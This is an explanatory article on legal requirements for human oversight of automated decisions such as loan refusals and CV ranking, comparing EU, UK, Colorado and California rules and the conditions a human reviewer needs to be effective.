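# Human oversight requirements for consequential automated decisions

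## What human oversight of an automated decision means

Human oversight of an automated decision means that people can check, change or stop a decision that a computer system makes, or largely prepares, about someone. Laws in Europe and the United States increasingly require it for consequential decisions, which materially affect a person's access to things like work, credit, housing, education, health care, insurance or public benefits. The system need not involve artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, counts both systems that apply fixed rules and systems that learn from data as automated decision-making. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions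 and can intervene if necessary.

That definition leaves open when the person acts, on what information, and for whose benefit. A single case makes the possibilities easier to see.

### One loan application

A hypothetical lender receives 1,200 applications for personal loans a day. Its system approves 840 and declines 360. One of the declined applications is from a self-employed electrician.

An electrician applying for a loan enters her income, rent and debts on a form, and the system fetches her file from a credit bureau. The file lists an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. A clerk who compared the form with the file could catch the mismatch at this stage, and so could the electrician, if the lender showed her the file.

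The system then uses the data to calculate a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. She scores 540, below the lender's minimum of 580. No one intervenes in the calculation, but people chose the inputs and set the minimum, perhaps months before she applied. Their choice of minimum decided the outcome for every applicant who scored near it.

An automated lending system declines loan applications that score below a cut-off. Before a decline takes effect, the lender can involve an underwriter (an employee who assesses loans). The underwriter may have to approve each decline, or may only have the power to stop one.

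The next step is the notice. An employee can check that its stated reasons match the case, and the electrician first learns from it that there is something to dispute. She can appeal by saying that the debt is not hers, sending proof, and asking for a person to reconsider. Weeks later, an auditor can sample old declines, notice that the bureau's name-matching fails unusually often, and have the data check repaired for future applicants.

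### In the loop, on the loop, after the fact

Three terms cover most of these positions. With a human in the loop, a decision cannot take effect until a person acts, as when the lender's 360 declines wait for an underwriter's approval. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect unless a person monitoring them intervenes, as when the declines go out at six o'clock except for those the underwriter has pulled. Retrospective review means checking decisions after they have taken effect, usually on a sample, as the auditor does.

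People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) note that "in the loop" can describe both a worker who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose defining the terms by the person's causal role in the process. A person is in the loop, and has a constitutive role, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, and has a corrective role, if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override one. They call the constitutive role a gate and the corrective role a switch.

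Human oversight of an automated decision can be constitutive, meaning that no decision exists until a person makes it. For example, a judge may be swayed by a computed risk of reoffending, but there is no parole or sentence until the judge decides. Oversight can also be corrective, as when an operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. The robots navigate and pick goods on their own, and the operator intervenes when something looks wrong.

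An older scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000 treats this difference as one more step towards machine authority. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see a change in kind, and the lender example gives their view some support, because the difference determines whether a decline that nobody has acted on is held or sent at six o'clock.

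A mandatory sign-off is constitutive no matter how routine it has become. Oversight is not constitutive when an underwriter watches the declines and deliberately lets them pass, even if the underwriter would have intervened in a bad one. The classification also depends on the process. A lender could require an underwriter to sign off on every decline but release approvals automatically, which would make the same underwriter a gate for 360 declines a day and a switch for 840 approvals.

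Corrective roles also differ in timing. Baum and Laux call oversight synchronous when a person can still intervene before the individual decision takes effect, even if the person reviews decisions in a batch at the end of the day. It is asynchronous when periodic review can only change how the system treats later cases, as with the lender's auditor. It is anticipatory when people set the limits within which the system will operate. The 580 cut-off is a design choice, and it counts as anticipatory oversight only if the lender keeps inspecting the results and can revise the number.

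The electrician's appeal fits this scheme awkwardly because it comes too late to be synchronous but aims to change the decision about her, not future ones. An appeal is probably best understood as opening a second decision process. The reviewer is a gate in that process, because no reconsidered decision can be made without the reviewer, and has a corrective role towards the original decline.

Baum and Laux draw a legal conclusion from this that is more contestable than the definitions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and lawyers widely read it as calling for a human in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which the Act subjects to strict duties because of their intended purpose. On Baum and Laux's account,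 oversight is corrective by nature, because an overseer stands outside the process, prepared and able to intervene, whereas a person who must click "approve" is part of it. They argue that a perfunctory gate can satisfy the wording of Article 22, so a well-run switch under Article 14 may protect people better.

That argument compares a switch that works well with a gate that works badly, so it does not show which is better when both work well. The two also fail differently when no one is available to review decisions. If the underwriter is ill, a gate leaves 360 applicants waiting, while a switch lets 360 declines go out unexamined. The gate loses this advantage once the underwriter approves everything without reading it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were operating on its own and to arrange oversight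 accordingly.

Often the same employee has to fill both roles. The lender's underwriter signs off each decline and is also the person best placed to notice that the system has started to go wrong. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable, although running a process makes it harder to view it critically. They suggest adding an independent layer, such as a manager who looks at patterns across decisions, and designing the system to show where the underwriter disagrees with an independent benchmark. They concede that neither measure removes the conflict.

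### What oversight is for

The overseer's position matters because oversight should catch errors, give the affected person a hearing, and make an identifiable person or organisation answerable for the outcome. An arrangement that does one of these well can fail completely at another.

Suppose the lender requires an underwriter to approve every decline and prints the underwriter's name on the letter. The underwriter's screen shows only the score and a button. The underwriter never sees the credit file, so the stray debt goes unnoticed, and the electrician has no chance to explain. It is also doubtful that this arrangement improves responsibility, because the underwriter takes the blame for a cut-off and a data feed that other people chose. The EDPS warns against a similar practice, using a human presence to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

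If the lender replaced the gate with a weekly audit, an auditor reading fifty declines side by side would have a fair chance of spotting the name-matching fault, which an underwriter handling one case at a time might mistake for bad luck. The audit is probably the lender's best option for finding systematic errors, but it doesn't help the electrician. The lender refused her loan weeks ago, and nobody has asked for her side.

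An appeals desk will very likely correct a loan refusal if the applicant can prove that the debt held against her is not hers. But it reviews only decisions that people appeal. Suppose a lender declines 360 applicants a day and approves 840. If one declined applicant in twenty appeals, the desk reviews 18 cases a day and the other 342 refusals go unexamined. Some of the 840 approvals are also mistakes, made to borrowers who cannot repay, and these go unexamined too because hardly anyone appeals against getting a loan.

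The UK's rules most plainly provide a hearing. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires an organisation that takes a significant decision solely by automated means to inform the person about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These measures all begin with the individual, and none obliges the organisation to look for errors that nobody has reported.

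Responsibility for a decision also requires the power to change it, as the 2020 school examinations in England showed. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but by the EDPS's account the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The experts in the group therefore could not answer for the result.

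### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The legal rule began as a limit on what an institution may let a computer decide about a person. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of human conduct on automated processing that profiled someone's personality. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile in decisions assessing conduct, but not as the sole basis. The law also gave people the right to know and challenge the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

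Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to every member state. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if the decision was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. There were exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Under the contract exception, an organisation had to either grant the person's request or protect their interests in some suitable way, such as letting them give their point of view, but the directive did not require a human to reconsider the decision.

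The GDPR replaced the Data Protection Directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and adds explicit consent to the exceptions. Where an organisation relies on consent or on the needs of a contract, the person has the right at least to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The word "solely", which dates from 1978, lets an organisation try to avoid the rule by adding a person to the process, whether or not that person contributes anything. Newer laws try to close this gap by requiring "meaningful" human involvement or review.

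### Which rules apply now

In early December 2026 two of the main European rules apply, and three further sets of duties have dates in the future.

| Rule | What it asks of people in the process | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Human intervention and a chance to contest, where the law permits a solely automated decision | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Information, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest | 5 February 2026 |
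| California's automated decision rules | An opt-out from the system or an appeal to a human reviewer, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Meaningful human review on request after an adverse outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Effective oversight by people while the system is in use | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

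The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, which were originally due in August 2026. Its preamble cites the late preparation of technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities and conformity checks. A lender in the EU must therefore comply with Article 22 now, but has another year before the law requires it to organise the oversight described in Article 14.

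California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CPPA, the state's privacy regulator. The duties for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions begin a year later, as the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) states. These businesses must then let people either opt out of the technology or appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) notes exceptions, including for certain hiring and admission tools.

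Colorado's position is less settled. Its broad 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, never took effect, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, lists a right to request meaningful human review and reconsideration after an adverse outcome. A law-firm analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, adds that the right extends only as far as review is commercially reasonable.

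By then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued to block the 2024 act, and the US government had joined the case on xAI's side. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, bars the state's attorney general from enforcing the act or any replacement from the same legislative session. The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI has yet to file under the new timetable.

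Lawyers disagree about when that request was due. Davis Wright Tremaine counts 28 days from the new statute, which gives 11 June 2026. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) counts from the end of the attorney general's rulemaking. The second reading fits the order better, since the order ties the deadline to "final adoption of rulemaking". The rules were still an interim draft in late October. At that point Crenshaw objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft kept the January start date, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

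There was no sign of a ruling by early December. Unless one comes, the Colorado act will take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it for the time being. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and the order also bars later enforcement against violations that occur before the cut-off.

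## Which decisions the rules cover

An organisation must provide human oversight only for decisions that a law covers. Each law defines its scope by what the person affected stands to gain or lose and by how much the system contributes to the outcome. The stakes that count are roughly the same across the laws, and all of them include loans, jobs and health care. The level of system contribution required varies, so one law can cover a CV-ranking tool when another does not cover the same use of it.

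### Decisions taken without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or status, such as the loss of a housing benefit. Refusing a loan is not a legal effect, because nobody has a legal right to a loan, but it counts as a similarly significant one. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, along with online recruitment without human involvement.

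The lender's 360 daily declines therefore fall under Article 22 if no one reviews them before they go out. If an underwriter properly considers each one, the declines are no longer based solely on automated processing, so Article 22 does not apply, however serious the effect on the applicant.

The European Commission has proposed loosening this rule. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban with listed exceptions and reports that the Commission wants to move away from the ban. Some member states resisted the proposal. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

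The UK's Article 22A, added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, keeps the same elements but defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as reliability or behaviour. This probably makes it harder for a lender to rely on an underwriter's signature as proof of human involvement when a score largely determined the outcome, although the Act sets no weight or threshold for profiling. Ministers could also change which decisions are covered without a new Act, because they can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement or a significant effect.

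The Act has a looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision is therefore out of scope if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked at it.

California's regulations cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement, and the regulations set conditions for what counts as involvement. The regulations apply only to decisions that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or health care, a list that does not include insurance or public benefits.

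### When another firm's score is the decision

These tests assume that one organisation both runs the system and makes the decision. In lending, though, a credit bureau often calculates the score and a bank acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau.

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to it because it only prepared decisions that its customers made.

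The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the court reasoned, the bureau would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, while the bank would have to explain a calculation it generally knew little about. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

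If the electrician's 540 had come from a bureau and the lender declined everyone below 580, the bureau would have taken a solely automated decision about her, even though it lends no money. If the lender's underwriter instead read low-scoring applicants' bank statements and approved a third of them, it would be much harder to argue that the lender drew strongly on the score. The court set no percentage threshold between these two situations, but relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

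Under the judgment, a credit bureau's score can be a decision under Article 22 even when a bank's underwriter reviews it, if the underwriter nearly always follows the score. The bureau then needs a legal ground for it. Whether the bank's own refusal is solely automated is a separate question that depends on what the underwriter did.

### Uses listed in the AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems rather than decisions, and it does so before a system is used. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within each area are high-risk. They include evaluating job candidates, deciding eligibility for essential public benefits, scoring creditworthiness, and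 assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on it until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It does not seem to have done so by early December. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national authorities to follow them.

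The draft states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because a person in the process cannot change what the system is for. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot also use that oversight to avoid the high-risk label. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters are free to override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

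Some exclusions from the list of high-risk uses are odd. The draft counts ordinary loans as essential services but leaves out leisure and travel loans and premium credit cards. A provider could thus sell a scoring system solely for holiday loans without meeting the high-risk duties, even if the system judged the same people on the same data as a high-risk one. The provider would have to show that the system had no other intended use. The list also leaves out tools that handle health insurance claims and tools for car and home insurance. Systems on the market before the high-risk rules apply generally need not comply unless their design changes significantly.

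#### The four exceptions and the rule on profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system whose use is on the list out of the high-risk class if the system does one of four limited jobs. The draft illustrates these limits with examples.

| Exempt job | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
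| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding unusual outcomes in completed eligibility checks | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a caseworker the general legal provisions | Answering legal questions about one applicant's eligibility |

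A system needs to meet only one of the four exceptions, and no separate assessment of whether it is dangerous is required. The European Commission wants authorities to read the exceptions narrowly because they remove protections for fundamental rights. All four rest on the system not materially influencing the outcome. Human involvement can help show that an exception applies, but only as evidence that the system's task is limited.

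A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exception. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. Predicting whether people will repay a loan is profiling, but sorting them by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The person profiled need not be the applicant. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions could otherwise qualify for an exception, but it stays high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

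Credit scores and candidate rankings evaluate people almost by definition. The rule on profiling therefore determines whether the rules cover most such tools, and their providers do not need to consider the four exceptions.

Providers decide whether an exception applies. They must document their assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, keep both duties but shorten the registration entry. A national authority that disagrees can require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can impose a penalty if the provider misclassified the system to avoid them.

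#### Linked systems and agents

A provider might try to divide a high-risk system into modules that each look harmless. In a hiring product, for example, one module might extract work histories from CVs, another might compare them with the job description, and a third might draft interview invitations. The extraction module could qualify as a narrow procedural task on its own. Under the draft, however, the three modules count as a single system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, and none of them can then use an exception.

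The draft extends this rule to agentic systems, in which AI agents coordinate and carry out linked actions. If the actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the whole system is high-risk. A component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and neither shapes nor contributes to outputs that materially influence an individual case.

This closes a loophole, but it means that whether the rules cover a tool depends on how it is connected to other parts. A file converter that only stores CVs for recruiters to search is exempt, but it can become part of a high-risk system when a provider builds it into a product that ranks candidates.

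### Colorado's test of influence

Like the GDPR, Colorado's law starts from the decision, but its coverage also depends on how the output affected that decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that organisations use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. It can do so by scoring, ranking, recommending or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

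The decision must concern one of seven domains:

- education
- employment
- buying or renting a home
- financial or lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

Less favourable prices or terms also count if they are likely to materially limit someone's access. A refusal or a materially worse offer can trigger the right to human review. An applicant who gets a loan on the usual terms has no right to review, even if a score played a large part in the decision.

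If a recruiter uses a ranking to choose which CVs to read first, the ranking alters how the decision is made, whoever gets the job. So in most cases, a recruiter will probably fail if they argue that the ranking made no difference because the company would have hired the same person without it. The argument is stronger if the recruiter settled on a candidate before opening the ranking.

Colorado's domains and Annex III have similar headings but differ in what they cover. Colorado includes insurance claims, which the European Commission leaves out. Colorado excludes advertising, while the EU lists targeted job advertisements. Colorado's employment domain requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, while the EU list extends to self-employed people who find work through online platforms. Colorado also excludes many fraud-prevention activities. The EU excludes fraud detection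 from the credit-scoring use, but the draft counts a tool as high-risk if it flags benefit applications for investigation, because a flag can delay or stop someone's payments.

### Three systems under five tests

Three cases show how the tests differ in practice. A lender declines applications with no underwriter involved. A recruiter receives 300 applications for one job, has a tool rank them, and reads only the top 20. A caseworker at a benefits office uses a tool to condense medical reports, checks the relevant parts of the original reports, and then decides.

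| Law | Automatic loan declines | CV-ranking tool | File-summarising tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Probably covered for the 280 unread applicants, not for the 20 the recruiter assesses | Not covered |
| UK, Article 22A | Covered | As under the GDPR | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | A listed use, but exempt |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
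| California | Covered, unless federal financial privacy law governs the data | As under the GDPR | Not covered |

All five laws cover the automatic declines. However, California's privacy act exempts personal information governed by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including much of what consumer lenders hold about their applicants.

The laws treat the CV tool differently. Nobody looked at the 280 lowest-ranked applicants, so their rejections seem to rest solely on automated processing, even though a recruiter made the hire. The recruiter chose to stop at 20, but that does not seem to count as considering the other applicants, just as people at the lender did not consider the electrician's application by choosing a minimum score of 580.

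If the recruiter reads all 300 CVs carefully and an underwriter reviews the 360 declines just as carefully, Article 22, its UK counterpart and California's rules no longer cover either set of decisions. The tools remain high-risk under the AI Act, and Colorado's law still applies unless the ranking and the score carry no weight in the decisions.

The laws differ here because they regulate different things. Article 22 protects people from decisions made by a machine alone, so it does not apply when a human makes the decision. The AI Act regulates products and places its main duties on providers, who cannot know how each customer will staff its recruitment office. Colorado's legislators were concerned with the influence of a system's output, which can affect a person as easily as an automated process.

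The summarising tool falls outside each test or is exempt, for different reasons. The GDPR, the UK's rules and California's definition exclude it because the caseworker makes the decision. California's rules would not apply anyway, since they cover businesses and not public agencies. Colorado excludes tools that organise information for human review if they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The European Commission gives a nearly identical tool as an example of an exempt system, but assumes that the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the original reports.

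If the tool adds the words "probably ineligible" to the top of each summary, the AI Act exemption no longer applies, and Colorado's exclusion very likely doesn't either. The other three answers stay the same because the caseworker still decides.

The exemption for summaries is justified only if caseworkers check the originals, because a summary that omits a diagnosis can change the outcome as much as a low score can. A caseworker with a long queue has an obvious reason to stop checking. The provider claims the exemption before the product is on sale and may never find out that caseworkers have stopped.

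### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

Where human involvement takes a decision out of scope, a firm has a reason to provide as little of it as the law will accept. Reviewing 360 declined applications a day takes an underwriter one hour at ten seconds each. At ten minutes each, it would take 60 hours, a full day's work for eight people.

A UK lender that declines an application with no human reviewer must let the applicant make her case and, if she asks, have a person intervene. If an underwriter's ten-second review counts as meaningful involvement, the automated-decision rules require neither, and the applicant is worse off than if no one had reviewed her application.

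In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that someone who routinely applies automated profiles without influencing the result does not count. The UK's requirement that involvement be "meaningful" and California's conditions for involvement serve the same purpose. Under these provisions a token review has no legal effect, but it can still be hard to detect. The lender's records will show an underwriter's name beside each decline whether or not the underwriter read the file. An authority would need to know how long each review took and how often the underwriter departed from the score.

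The AI Act and Colorado's law largely remove this incentive, but firms still have a reason to understate what a tool does. A vendor might call a ranking a "sorted view", or an employer might insist that a score was only background information. The European Commission anticipates something similar in its example of a background-check tool, where human review is formally part of the process but the risk scores heavily influence who advances. Understatement is probably the easier abuse to catch, because an authority can test a tool's output but has to reconstruct how much attention an underwriter paid to a decision months ago.

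### The complaint about harmless tools

A test based on influence could also be too broad and cover software that nobody needs protection from. Almost any office tool influences decisions to some extent, and Colorado's basic definition of automated decision-making technology includes anything that uses computation on personal data to produce information for a decision about someone.

Colorado and California have both responded to the complaint by limiting what their rules cover. The Colorado General Assembly excluded calculators, spell-checkers, databases and ordinary spreadsheets by name, along with routine scheduling and narrow procedural tasks. California's privacy agency went further. A 2024 draft of its regulations also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the agency dropped that part before adopting the rules.

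Given these exclusions, the complaint has limited force against Colorado's law, which covers a tool only if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The complaint has more force against the EU's draft guidelines, which treat as high-risk a tool that searches databases for candidates who meet criteria a recruiter has typed in, such as years of experience. A recruiter could run much the same search by hand. The case for including the tool is that it determines which candidates the recruiter hears about, but the provider must then meet all the high-risk duties for what may be little more than a filter. Even an exempt provider must write an assessment and register, though that burden is modest.

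It is also hard to tell in advance which tools are harmless. The AI Act's preamble gives searching and linking files as examples of preparatory work, but the electrician lost her loan because a bureau's software linked someone else's debt to her name. Under the European Commission's approach, an AI matching tool that forms part of a scoring system would count as high-risk along with the rest of the system. The same tool might be exempt if a provider sold it separately for tidying customer records. Colorado excludes databases unconditionally, while California excludes them only if they do not replace human decision-making.

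## What a human reviewer must be able to do

To help the electrician whose application was declined, an underwriter must be able to see her credit file, recognise that the unpaid debt belongs to someone else, and change the outcome. The underwriter must also care enough to look. Laws that distinguish real reviews from token ones mostly do so by listing such abilities, though the lists differ in which ones they omit.

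### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identifies four conditions a person must meet to do that.

The reviewer needs what the paper calls causal power, which means that some action open to them must really change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an override that the organisation ignores by default. The reviewer also needs enough information about the situation to tell when to act and what the action will do. They need self-control, which the paper defines as being able to choose any available action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, they need fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a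 university admissions system may have all the necessary power, knowledge and self-control, and still override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

*Don't blame me* (2026) adopts an account of moral responsibility in which a person is responsible for an outcome if they have power, knowledge and self-control with respect to it. A reviewer who lacks one of these is therefore the wrong person to blame. Overseers seem to sense this. The paper's experiment involving a drone crash found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one.

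The conditions do not specify how much is enough. A reviewer must have "sufficient" knowledge, meaning whatever lets the reviewer achieve the goal, so a lender cannot use the definition to determine whether a two-hour course is adequate. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and an admissions tool have different requirements. The conditions are more useful for finding gaps in a rule than for deciding how much it should require.

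### What each law asks for

The Colorado General Assembly's definition of meaningful human review is the most detailed of the four legal standards. It requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must have training, consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. Trade secrets such as source code stay protected. Much of this information has to come from the developer, who must give deployers the system's known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review.

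The important words for the electrician are "primary evidence", which the act does not define. An underwriter may know that unpaid debts weigh heavily in the score and still have no reason to doubt her score of 540. The mistake is visible only in her own records. Even the bureau's file might show just one unpaid debt under her name, while the original creditor's record would show a different date of birth. A lender could argue that the creditor's record was not "available".

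The UK standard comes from draft guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, sets out five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
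- have the ability to influence that outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests

The person should apply these criteria to every decision before the organisation acts on it. Spot checks do not count, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Having helped to design the system does not count either. A companion chapter, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), applies nearly the same criteria to a reviewer who reconsiders an automated decision at someone's request, and adds that this reviewer should see the original facts and any new evidence the requester sends. The consultation closed on 29 May. The law firm Edwin Coe, in its note *AI and recruitment*, expected the final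 guidance later in 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December.

In California, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these conditions is missing, the law firm Kegler Brown explains, the decision counts as made without human involvement. The National Law Review, a legal news site, expects the authority requirement to push the work towards fairly senior staff. California does not prescribe how reviewers learn to interpret and use the output. An earlier draft would have required businesses to identify, in a risk assessment, their policies, procedures and training for automated decisions. According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency removed that duty, along with language about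 evaluating the need for human involvement.

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not specify what those people must examine in a particular case.

| Condition | Colorado | UK draft guidance | California | AI Act, Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
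| Means to intervene | Authority to approve, modify or override | Authority to alter the decision before it applies | Authority to make or change the decision | Authority |
| Access to information | Primary evidence, training, the output's limits and main factors | Training, plus the data and factors behind the decision | Ability to interpret the output, plus other relevant information | Competence and training |
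| Freedom to act | Indirectly: no defaulting to the output | Partly: discretion | Not covered | Possibly: support |
| Fitting intentions | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The consequences of failing to meet these requirements also differ. In the UK and California, an inadequate review makes the decision subject to the rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, the lender has failed to provide the review that the applicant requested. Under the AI Act, the deployer has breached a staffing duty.

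None of the standards requires the reviewer to want to do the job well. Sterz and colleagues attribute this gap in the AI Act to the law's concern with actions rather than motives, and they expect the Act's large penalties to encourage good behaviour. But those penalties fall on organisations, so they affect an underwriter only through the employer, who may care more about keeping the queue short. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely, but accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

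A reviewer of good character can still have conflicting interests. A personnel manager who is supposed to invite only the strongest candidates may also be responsible for correcting unfair rankings, and the only way to correct them may be to invite people who look weaker on paper. Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system's output is probably the most practical legal approach, because it covers both lazy and conflicted reviewers without requiring proof of what they were thinking.

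### Reviewers who are hard to classify

Review by an underwriter who sees only the score fails in Colorado, where the reviewer must consider primary evidence, and under the UK draft, which expects attention to the underlying data. It very likely fails in California too. The lender might reply that no other information is relevant because its policy makes the score decisive, but under that policy the underwriter could not have changed the outcome.

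Article 26(2) is less clear. A competent, trained underwriter with full authority meets its wording, unless the "support" it requires includes supplying the file. Article 14 of the Act, which covers how providers must design systems for oversight, requires that overseers can correctly interpret the system's output, but Sterz and colleagues point out that its list of abilities never mentions the input. The electrician's score was correctly calculated from someone else's debt, so an underwriter could interpret it perfectly and still turn her down.

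A harder case is an underwriter who may override any decline but must justify each override to a manager. The underwriter formally has all the authority the four standards require, but disagreeing with the system takes more work than agreeing. Sterz and colleagues think that having to answer for one's decisions can make a person more attentive, but they also expect some reviewers in this position to let a bad output stand because those reviewers doubt they could explain an override. The EDPS describes a similar hesitation among operators who fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right.

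The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers had to be confident nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The five criteria in the 2026 draft do not repeat the point, though "discretion" may be broad enough to include it. How the manager uses the override reports matters more than whether they exist. The underwriter still decides if the manager reads them to learn where the score goes wrong, but a manager who reverses most overrides holds the authority without having read the file. A lender could remove much of the pressure to follow the score by asking for a short reason whether the underwriter accepts or overrides it.

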